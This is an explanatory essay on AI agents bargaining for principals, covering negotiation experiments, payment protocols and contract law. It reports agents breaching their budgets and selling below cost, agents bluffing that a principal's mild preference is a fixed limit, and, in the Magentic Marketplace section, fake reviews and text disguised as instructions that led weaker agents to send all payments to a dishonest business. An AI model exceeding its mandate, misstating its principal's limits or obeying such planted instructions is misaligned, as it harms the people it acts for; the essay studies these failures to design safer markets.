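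Participants represented by Haiku didn't notice that they had done worse. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus had represented them and 4.06 when Haiku had. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't significant. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference.

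The fairness scores are weaker evidence than they look. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, deals unfair to Haiku buyers and deals unfair to Haiku sellers would cancel out and leave an average near 4. The rankings don't have this problem, but 28 people are too few to detect a modest preference. A loss of $2.50 on a used item with no market price would also be hard to notice.

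The tone participants requested made no detectable difference to sales or prices. One asked to come across as "nice and not a haggler", while another wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggression. Their goods were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Their goods that sold fetched about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the gap was about $1 and no longer significant. Buyers who had asked for aggression paid $0.56 more, which was also not significant.

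Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data support that only loosely. The buyers' estimate and its p-value of 0.778 imply a 95% range from about $3.30 saved to about $4.50 overpaid. An aggressive briefing could therefore have saved buyers more than Opus did without showing up in the results. The higher asking prices were also part of the briefing and may have raised the sale prices, although owners of better goods would also have asked for more.

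The agents followed instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to act as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it sold a toy dog while "gazing wistfully at the sunset".

Missing information did more obvious harm. One agent judged its principal's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because a ten-minute interview hadn't revealed that he had it. In Project Swap, a later book-trading experiment, Anthropic measured how well agents knew their principals' preferences. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents ranked the same ten after a five-minute chat. Agent and principal agreed on which of two books was better in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals.

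Project Deal was a pilot. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues in a market that the organisers hadn't tried to make competitive. A supplier with a $50,000 contract at stake would behave differently. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its best model gets better deals. But the random assignment and published p-values make the result easier to trust than a vendor's usual claims, and Anthropic also reported that participants didn't notice the benefit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about weaker models in simulated sales.

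The shared channel also limits what Project Deal can show about direct bargaining. Other agents could see an advertisement and bid, as they did for the ruby, so the market worked more like a classifieds site than a private negotiation. Rival bids can protect a seller with a weak agent, which suggests the gap between models could be larger in private negotiations. But Opus may have gained partly by attracting rival bids, which it couldn't do with only one counterparty.

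### When people write their own prompts

Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the opposite in *Agentic Interactions*. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would create a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulation as often as they liked. Participants' bonuses rose with the surplus their agents won.

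Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in results. The wording of the prompts accounted for about 63% of the variation. Imas and colleagues measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The prompt writers' characteristics, such as their personality and experience, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no access to them. Switching to better models made little difference.

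When people bargained directly over the same car, their results varied no more than the agents' did, and perhaps less. In its abstract, *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and treats it as a possible new source of inequality. It also reports that the influence of gender and personality sometimes reversed when agents bargained instead.

The prompts differed in content as well as tone. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, a bad prompt only set strict limits, such as a minimum and maximum price, while a good one described a strategy and the overall goal. An agent given only limits has no guidance on what to offer first, how fast to concede or what to do when the other side stalls.

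The contest at MIT is further evidence that prompts matter. Its organisers describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) how participants designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) counts 286 prompt writers and describes prompt strategy as a central driver of the results.

Several differences could reconcile these results with Project Deal:

- Anthropic's participants talked for a few minutes and Claude collected the details, so their agents' instructions may have been fairly uniform. The Camry participants wrote a whole strategy, with examples to learn from, unlimited practice and a bonus for doing well.
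- Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, aggression. Embeddings capture everything in a prompt, including the opening offer and the plan for concessions. They also contain so many numbers that they can fit chance patterns, which would inflate the 63%.
- Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest. A comparison between two models that can both handle a simple price negotiation would show less.
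- The Camry agents haggled over one car with one counterparty. In Project Deal they also had to find good matches among hundreds of items, which gave a more capable model more ways to pull ahead.

The two teams also used different measures, one a share of variation and the other an average gain in dollars. These can't be compared, so both teams could be right about their own market. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the findings and says its own doesn't settle the question.

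Project Swap partly settles this. Anthropic re-ran each book market dozens of times, varying both the models and the instructions, and again found that the model had the larger effect on negotiating outcomes. This is stronger evidence than Project Deal, where participants chose their own tone. But the researchers wrote the alternative instructions, so we can't tell from the result how much a principal's care in writing instructions affects the outcome.

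The advice for a buyer at the mill is the same whoever is right. A better model is usually the easier improvement, because choosing one takes no skill. Rehearsing the prompt against a simulated merchant is also cheap, and it can reveal a missing instruction before it costs money.

### Using a mandate as a commitment

A mandate tells the agent what its principal wants, but it can also put pressure on the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that forfeits him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can't expect to get $17,000, because that would cost the buyer $22,000. If she prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, she has to accept.

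An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling pointed out that a principal can give an agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change and let the other side see them. In the Camry negotiation, a buyer's agent that visibly can't go above $19,000 would win $3,000 of the $4,000 surplus if the seller's agent was free to accept.

Economists later developed this idea into the theory of *strategic delegation*, in which a principal gives its agent a goal different from its own. Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied competing firms whose owners can reward managers for sales as well as profit. A manager with such a contract produces more than a manager rewarded only for profit, and a rival that knows this cuts its own output. When the owners of both firms use these contracts, both firms produce more and earn less than if neither owner had used them.

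Rigid limits create the same trap in bargaining. Suppose a deal is worth $100 to the two principals together. Each can tell its agent to be flexible or to refuse anything less than $60. Two flexible agents split the $100 equally, and a flexible agent facing a rigid one gets the remaining $40.

| | Merchant's agent is flexible | Merchant's agent insists on $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mill's agent is flexible | $50 each | Mill $40, merchant $60 |
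| Mill's agent insists on $60 | Mill $60, merchant $40 | No deal |

If both insist, their demands add up to $120 and they lose the whole $100. Insisting gains the mill $10 if the merchant is flexible but costs it $40 if the merchant insists too, so it pays only if the merchant is less than 20% likely to insist. If each side insists exactly 20% of the time, neither principal can do better by changing its policy. They then lose one deal in 25 and earn an average of $48 each, compared with $50 if neither could issue rigid instructions.

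In the Camry experiment, Imas and colleagues found that results clustered at an even split and at zero surplus. Rigid prompts on both sides may have prevented a deal in some of the zero-surplus cases, although agents that ran out of rounds would produce the same result.

A rigid limit can also prevent a deal when only one side has one, because the principal setting it seldom knows how far the other side can go. Suppose the Camry's buyer knows only that the seller's lowest acceptable price is between $18,000 and $22,000, with every figure equally likely. The buyer's best take-it-or-leave-it limit is $20,000, which saves $2,000 half the time and loses the sale the other half. A limit of $19,000 would save $3,000 but succeed only a quarter of the time.

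### When the other side can verify the limit

A commitment works only if the other side believes it before settling its own position. Katz (1991) showed that in simple settings a secret contract between a principal and its agent gives no strategic advantage. The other side can't see the agent's instructions, so it can't respond to them, and it will expect the principal to choose whatever instructions serve the principal best.

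An agent's claim about its principal's limits is poor evidence of what those limits are. Pan and colleagues use the term *preference hardening* for when an agent presents its principal's mild preference to the other side as a fixed constraint. A language model can write "my client will not allow more than $230" even if the client never said so. If agents commonly bluff like this, a merchant has good reason to ignore such claims, including true ones.

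Showing the merchant the agent's instructions isn't enough either. The mill could fake them, and the model might not obey even genuine instructions written in prose. Better evidence would be a fixed check in code that blocks any price above $230, with a trusted outsider or secure hardware confirming that the check is running. The mill could still replace the agent with one that has a limit of $240, or telephone the merchant with a higher offer. The merchant therefore has to verify both what the agent can do and that the mill can't change its mind.

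This is most plausible in a few situations. A city council may have voted on a public budget that its purchasing department has no power to exceed. A large retailer may apply the same published limit to hundreds of suppliers, so that one exception would encourage the rest to ask for more. Two firms that trade every month can each learn whether the other's final offers are really final. A principal could also copy Schelling's house buyer and leave a deposit with a bank, which it forfeits if it pays more than the stated limit.

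Letting an agent consult its principal helps it adapt to surprises but makes its refusal to go past its limit less credible. If the mill's agent can ask for permission to go above $230, the merchant should wait for it to ask. Pan and colleagues found that consultation raised payouts, but the other side's agent couldn't see the private channel between agent and principal, so their experiment didn't test a visible commitment.

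For a single purchase of wheat, the mill will seldom have a credible way to commit to a limit below what it can pay. Suppose it secretly gives its agent a limit of $230 although it could pay up to $244. A merchant who thinks the agent is bluffing may hold out for $240, and the agent will walk away from a price the mill would have accepted. The mill does better to give the agent its real limit, with a low opening offer and a plan for conceding slowly.

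## Finding a counterparty and establishing whom it binds

The mill's agent now has a price limit, a deadline and a list of acceptable terms, but nobody to bargain with. An exchange admits its members in advance, and its clearing house guarantees their trades. To buy directly, the agent has to find merchants, choose among their offers, and check that the other agent can bind its firm and that the firm will deliver the wheat.

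### How agents search and choose

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market built to study how agents find and choose trading partners. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find the business that offered everything at the lowest price, but it didn't know most prices or extras until it asked. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent.

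A central server registered the agents, answered searches, carried messages and handled payments. Only customers' agents could search. A business's agent could send a formal proposal listing items and prices, which the customer's agent accepted by paying. This setup is a venue, closer to a food-delivery app than to two firms writing to each other. The results are therefore more relevant to choosing among offers than to haggling.

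The researchers valued a fully satisfied request at twice the average price of the items and a partial match at zero. If the items cost $12 on average, a complete match was worth $24, so a customer who paid $10 for one gained $14. A customer who paid $9 at a restaurant that lacked the requested outdoor seating lost the full $9.

When agents wrote their own search queries and received ten results at a time, the leading commercial models did better than two simple rules, which were to pick at random among businesses with the right menu or to pick the cheapest of them without checking the extras. When the server instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so most of their difficulty was in finding candidates rather than questioning them.

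Longer lists of candidates made the results worse. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that unsuitable businesses cluttered the agents' input and often submitted their proposals first.

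Proposals that arrived first had a large advantage. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and the third almost never. The paper puts the advantage at 10 to 30 times, though for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). The order of search results had much less effect on the leading models.

If the competing proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. But an agent with this habit may also stop before a better offer arrives. Stopping early could explain the losses from longer search lists, but so could the larger number of unsuitable businesses the agents had to sort through.

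Some businesses in the experiment used dishonest descriptions containing invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the false instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

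Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026. Related work suggests that order still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing cue, reports a strong bias towards options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026) requires a booking agent to pass a test for the first-proposal effect before its choices count as evidence of what it prefers. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer varied widely from run to run, and the other side's opening offers then clustered around it.

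The mill can remove the reward for speed with a few lines of ordinary code that hold all offers until noon, shuffle them and show them to the model together. Repeating the comparison in several orders would show whether the model is just picking the offer at the top.

### Four questions about the other agent

Suppose the best offer comes from an agent that introduces itself as Prairie Grain's sales agent. The mill must then answer four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

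| Question | What could be wrong | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | A copycat is using the name of Prairie Grain's agent | A digital signature that matches a key on Prairie Grain's own website |
| Whom does it represent? | A broker with no wheat is running it | Confirmation from Prairie Grain through a known telephone number |
| What may it agree to? | It may quote prices but not sell | A signed statement of its powers, with limits and an expiry date |
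| Can its principal pay or deliver? | Prairie Grain has already sold its wheat, or is going bankrupt | A credit check, a bank guarantee or payment on delivery |

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone can use the published key to check that a message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it, but this check can't show that the holder has any wheat.

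The checks also take time. An hour spent confirming a merchant's identity and credit is reasonable for a $23,000 purchase but would use up the gain from a $50 one. An exchange spreads that work over thousands of trades by vetting each member once. Firms that trade privately can save some of this work by buying repeatedly from the same few merchants.

### What the protocols supply

Software companies have written several protocols for dealings between agents. One of them, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers messages. Each agent publishes a "card" that tells other agents what it can do and how to reach it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* calls version 1.0 the first stable specification. Older versions remain in circulation. According to Agentic AI Foundation guidance based on software checked in August 2026, a request that doesn't state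 its version is treated as version 0.3.

The Linux Foundation says A2A standardises how agents "discover, communicate, and transact". In the A2A specification, agents negotiate whether to exchange text, files or structured data. Two agents can also haggle over A2A, as two people can by email, and developers can add their own bargaining rules.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers authority to pay. In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed digital permission, which is much narrower than the full brief a principal gives its agent. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes one procedure for a person who approves the final purchase and another for a person who will be away.

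Suppose the mill's buyer will be away. She approves a set of constraints, such as 100 tonnes of bread wheat for no more than $24,400, on a screen run by fixed code, not a language model. Her signature creates an *open mandate*, which contains her agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then finds a merchant and agrees on a price. The merchant sends a signed order for $23,000, and the agent signs a *closed mandate* for exactly that order. Before any money moves, the merchant checks the goods against the buyer's constraints, and the company holding the mill's payment details checks the payment. These checks must also run in fixed code, so that an order for $25,000 would fail even if the merchant's agent had persuaded the buyer's agent to accept it.

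The buyer should consider whether to put its price limit in the permission to purchase or in the separate permission to pay. The merchant has to see any constraint it checks, so a limit in the permission to purchase would show Prairie Grain how much more it could have charged. That wouldn't affect the present deal but could raise the price of the next one. A limit in the permission to pay would go to the payment company instead.

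AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection of the first. The specification places this duty on the shopping agent, even though it treats that agent as a potential attacker. A faulty agent could therefore show the same mandate to two merchants. Each would see a valid signature, so someone who could see both purchases would have to catch the duplicate.

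AP2 doesn't cover how an agent works out what its user wants or how it bargains. The current version also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The protocol may change as Google hands it over to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is using contributions from Google and Mastercard to draft specifications for purchases by agents, in a group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

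x402, the posted-price payment standard, largely avoids the question of identity. As Aldridge explains, the buyer needs no account with the seller, because the seller releases the data or service only after the payment settles. This protects a seller of downloads from buyers who can't pay. A mill that paid for wheat this way would still have to trust the merchant to send it.

Aldridge describes ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025 that defines three public registers on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls. The first gives each agent an identity and a registration file, the second collects feedback from the agent's clients, and the third records independent checks of its work. A long record of good feedback would reassure the mill if it came from genuine customers, but someone could register a thousand agents and have them praise one another. Registration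 also doesn't prove that Prairie Grain authorised the agent using its name.

None of these protocols includes a method for reaching a fair price or for deciding which of two mills should get a merchant's last 100 tonnes. Aldridge lists the second question as unanswered and has proposed a method for it. Each agent reports how much its principal cares about each feature of the goods, and a central program then assigns the goods. In 100 simulated markets, 15.6% of agents got something worth less to them than an average random draw, compared with 50.3% when the goods were handed out at random. But an agent could sometimes gain by misreporting its principal's preferences. Somebody would also have to run the program, so the two mills would again be trading through a venue.

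### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

Every US state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which dates from 1999. Section 14 lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule that applies as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

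Under Section 14, a contract can be formed without a human agreeing to it. The section doesn't address a program agreeing to the wrong thing, and it leaves the contract's terms and effect to ordinary law. The official comment on the Act describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The comment also anticipates programs that learn from experience, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them.

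The law treats human agents differently from tools. If a purchasing manager agrees to a price above her limit, the firm must still honour the deal if its own conduct gave the merchant good reason to think she had the power to make it. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. If the merchant had no such reason, the firm can usually refuse. A tool has no authority to exceed, so a court that treats the AI agent as a tool would start by assuming that the mill made the agreement itself.

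UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The law expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models often do (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't avoid attribution solely because the outcome was surprising.

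Article 8 of the Model Law contains an exception that countries can choose to leave out. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

The best-known court case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), involved much simpler programs than AI agents. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, so the program lost access to outside prices.

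B2C2's software normally based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. Its designer had added a fallback price so that the software could keep running if there were too few of them. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, a cryptocurrency, or about 250 times the market rate. Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's software could force them to buy it back at the best price available if their collateral seemed too low. It did so, and B2C2 sold to them at the fallback price.

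In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had bought the ether by mistake.

In general, the law lets a party escape a contract for such a one-sided mistake only if the other side knew about it, and a program doesn't know anything. The majority therefore looked at the person who programmed B2C2's software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, it asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The court considered his knowledge at any time from writing the program to the formation of the contract. It found that he hadn't contemplated such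 a mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong, regardless of what the programmer had in mind beforehand.

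### When the agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose the mill tells its agent to pay no more than $244 a tonne, and the agent agrees to buy 100 tonnes at $250, which is $600 more than the limit allowed. The mill would very probably have to pay under any of these approaches, because the merchant had no way of knowing about the limit and $250 is an ordinary opening price for wheat. Any remedy the mill has would be against whoever supplied the agent.

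If the agent instead agrees to $2,500 a tonne, the merchant can see that the decimal point is in the wrong place. Article 8 would probably release the mill, and so would Mance's test. The majority's approach in *Quoine* is harder to apply, because the Singapore Court of Appeal gave weight to the fact that B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input. That program's designer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, whereas Prairie Grain's language model generated the $2,500 figure during a conversation, without anyone at the company choosing it.

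A court could ask what Prairie Grain's staff knew when they wrote the agent's instructions, but they may never have considered such a price. The agent's working notes, however, might contain the sentence "this looks like an error, accept quickly". It is unsettled whether the firm would then have "known" about the mistake. Counting only human knowledge would create a bad incentive, because a merchant would be legally safer not reading its agent's notes. An objective test such as Mance's avoids the problem.

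A price of $300 a tonne would be the hardest case. It is well above the exchange price of $236, but a mill about to run out of flour might pay it, so the merchant may honestly believe the deal is intentional. For goods and services with no exchange price, such as a used machine or a cleaning contract, even a much larger error could look like an eager buyer's offer.

The first condition in Article 8 may also become harder to meet as AI agents become more familiar. Each published experiment in which agents overspend weakens a firm's claim that it couldn't have expected its own agent to do so. That claim would be especially hard to defend if the firm ran its agent without a price check in code.

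If a fraudster runs an agent under Prairie Grain's name, the Model Law's default rule attributes the agent's promises to the fraudster. The mill may then have a valid contract with someone it will never find. Prairie Grain owes the mill nothing unless some other rule makes it responsible, perhaps because it carelessly let the fraudster use its systems.

The parties can settle some of these points themselves before the agents start talking. Article 7 lets them agree on how to attribute an agent's actions. For example, they could agree that a message binds a firm only if it is signed with a particular key. Standard wording is still being drafted. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was a working draft in May 2026, and the European Law Institute had not adopted it.

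The mill can also tell every merchant at the outset that its agent has no power to commit it to more than $30,000 without a buyer's signature. A merchant who read that notice and then accepted a $300,000 offer from the agent could hardly claim to have relied on the offer in good faith. Because $30,000 for 100 tonnes is well above the mill's real limit of $24,400, the notice reveals little about what the mill would pay. The notice does not stop the agent from paying $29,000, so the mill still needs the $24,400 limit in code.

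## Exchanging offers: overspending, overpaying and deadlock

The mill's agent and the merchant now start exchanging offers. In economic theory, the price depends mostly on which side loses less by waiting. Language-model agents have often reached different outcomes. In experiments, some spent money their principals didn't have, some paid more than the list price, and some kept haggling long after it was clear that no deal was possible.

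### How patience divides the surplus

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out exactly how patience divides a known surplus when two sides take turns making offers. Suppose the mill proposes first. The merchant can refuse and make its own proposal, but by then the deal will be worth less to it. The mill therefore only has to offer the merchant what that later proposal is worth today. The merchant reasons the same way on its own turn. Let *x* be the share the mill keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share the merchant keeps when it proposes. If one round of delay leaves the mill with a fraction *m* of the deal's value and the merchant with a fraction *s*, then

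- 1 − *x* = *s* × *y*, which makes the merchant indifferent between accepting and waiting, and
- 1 − *y* = *m* × *x*, which does the same for the mill.

Solving these two equations gives the mill's share:

*x* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *m* × *s*)

The merchant will accept no less than $228 a tonne and the mill will pay no more than $244, which leaves a surplus of $16 a tonne to divide. If they exchange one offer a day, and each day's delay costs the mill 3% of the deal's value and the merchant 1%, the mill keeps 25.2% of the surplus and pays about $240 a tonne.

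If the two agents exchanged an offer every minute instead, it would hardly matter who went first, because they would lose so little value between offers. But the mill would still get only 24.8%, because it loses three times as much as the merchant from each day of waiting.

If neither side lost anything by waiting, patience could not determine the price. *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) works through this case. When both sides know which round is the last, whoever makes the final offer takes the whole surplus, because the other side can only accept or get nothing. When there is no last round and one side makes all the offers, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium, and so can endless refusal.

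The mill has told its agent to stop negotiating at noon on Thursday, and this result is a good reason to keep that deadline secret. A merchant that knew the deadline could stall all week and make its only serious offer at 11:59.

Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost for each round. If the mill's agent costs one cent a message and the merchant's costs two, and the mill proposes first, the mill gets the entire $1,600 surplus on 100 tonnes. A one-cent difference is unlikely to decide a real negotiation. Osborne and Rubinstein note that people often refuse offers they find insulting, and that many experiments end with splits between one half and two thirds.

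### Five budgets for one car

Zhu and colleagues gave AI agents fairly simple instructions and tested how they bargained. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate the seller's wholesale cost for each. They ran negotiations over 50 of them. The seller's agent knew the list price and the wholesale cost, and was instructed not to sell below cost. The buyer's agent knew the list price and had a budget it was not allowed to exceed.

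The buyer opened the negotiation, and the two agents took turns for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o read the messages in each round, recorded the seller's latest price and classified the buyer's response as accepting, refusing or continuing.

Each of the nine models played both roles against every model, including itself. With five budgets for each product, this comes to 20,250 negotiations if every pairing ran in full. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

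A car with a list price of $30,000 and a wholesale cost of $26,000 shows how the budgets worked:

| Budget level | How Zhu and colleagues set it | Budget for the car | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% above list price | $36,000 | A deal between $26,000 and $30,000 |
| Retail | List price | $30,000 | A deal between $26,000 and $30,000 |
| Middle | Halfway between cost and list price | $28,000 | A deal between $26,000 and $28,000 |
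| Wholesale | Cost | $26,000 | A deal at exactly $26,000, or none |
| Low | 20% below cost | $20,800 | No deal |

### Budget breaches and sales below cost

A *budget breach* is a deal at a price above the buyer's budget, and a *sale below cost* is a deal at a price below the seller's wholesale cost. The rate of each is a percentage of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal.

| Model | Budget breaches | Sales below cost |
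|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

All the breaches happened at the three lowest of the five budget levels, where the average rate was about 10.4% for GPT-3.5 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This may explain why the paper's text reports that both models exceeded their budgets in over 10% of cases, although the overall figure for GPT-3.5 is 6.25%.

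At the low budget, every deal harms at least one principal. If the car sells for $24,000, the buyer exceeds its budget by $3,200 and the seller loses $2,000. Sales below cost were most common at this budget level, reaching almost 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below cost at this level, though it never did at the other four.

A model that bargained well didn't always follow its instructions. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, but its breach rate was more than seven times that of GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues found that better negotiators generally had fewer failures of all kinds, with a correlation of −0.67, but they compared only six models.

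GPT-4o's judgments add some uncertainty, because it could misread an ambiguous reply and count an unfinished negotiation as a breach. There is also some doubt about which model was responsible for which failure, because the text attributes budget breaches to buyers and sales below cost to sellers, but the chart's caption does the reverse.

### When the budget becomes the price

An agent can stay within its budget and still *overpay*, which Zhu and colleagues define as agreeing to a price above the list price. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes overpaid when they had the high budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not.

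The transcripts show how this often happened. Early in the conversation, the seller's agent asks how much the buyer can spend, and the buyer's agent answers "$36,000". The seller's agent had no reason to ask for more than the $30,000 list price, but now it might ask for $35,000. The buyer's agent haggles the price down to $33,000 and accepts because that is within its budget. The buyer pays $3,000 more than the list price, and the seller makes $7,000 on a car that should have earned it at most $4,000.

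The disclosed budget acts as an *anchor*, a number that later offers move towards. The buyer's agent judges its success by how far the price is from $36,000, when it should compare the price with the list price.

Zhu and colleagues say that the agents revealed their budgets despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. That instruction appears in the paper's outline of the buyer's prompt but not in the full version in its appendix, so it is unclear whether the agents ignored it or never received it.

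Setting a limit of $36,000 in code wouldn't have prevented the overpayment. As with the mill's wheat, the limit should have been the cost of buying elsewhere, which was $30,000 here, rather than the money available.

Larger budgets also went with smaller discounts. The average discount from the list price differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the most and least successful budget levels, which would be $2,700 on the car. Zhu and colleagues call this *early settlement*. They say a buyer's agent with plenty of money tends to accept once the price falls below its budget, even though its instructions are to get the lowest price possible.

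Part of this gap is arithmetic. To buy the car within budget, a buyer with $26,000 needs a discount of at least 13%, and one with $28,000 needs at least 7%, however badly they bargain. The fairest comparison is between the $30,000 and $36,000 budgets, since neither requires a discount. A small budget can also work as a commitment if the seller believes it, like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer.

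### Haggling without end

Zhu and colleagues define a *deadlock* as a negotiation that reaches the 30-round limit with neither an agreement nor a clear refusal. Deadlocks were most common when weaker models had to buy with low budgets, and Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to them. The seller's agent would state its lowest price, and the buyer's agent would keep asking for less instead of leaving.

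A deadlock loses the buyer little except computing time if it has $20,800 to spend on a car that cost the seller $26,000, but the buyer may miss a good deal if it has $28,000. In either case, the buyer's principal could have used the time to approach another seller.

The agents had little reason to stop, because their instructions didn't penalize delay or mention the 30-round limit. A principal could, for example, tell its agent to make a final offer after three rounds in which neither side has changed its offer, and to leave if the other side refuses. A one-round limit would be too strict, because the seller might be about to concede.

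### What a weaker model costs

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a principal loses by using a weaker model than the other side does. They compared the average payments in 39 cases where all seven pairings of models reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,423,090 | – |
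| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,454,633 | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | $1,314,796 | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

The changes here come from the dollar amounts. Some of the paper's own percentages differ slightly, such as 2.09% for the Qwen2.5-7B buyer.

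When the price falls, the seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. Suppose two strong agents would agree on $29,000 for a car that cost the seller $26,000, for a profit of $3,000. A price 7% lower, $26,970, leaves a profit of $970, about two thirds less. A price 14% lower is below the seller's cost.

The averages are so high because the products include real estate, and expensive properties dominate the percentages. The average discount better reflects an ordinary purchase. It was 6.1% between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and 3.0% when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, a difference of more than $900 on a $30,000 product.

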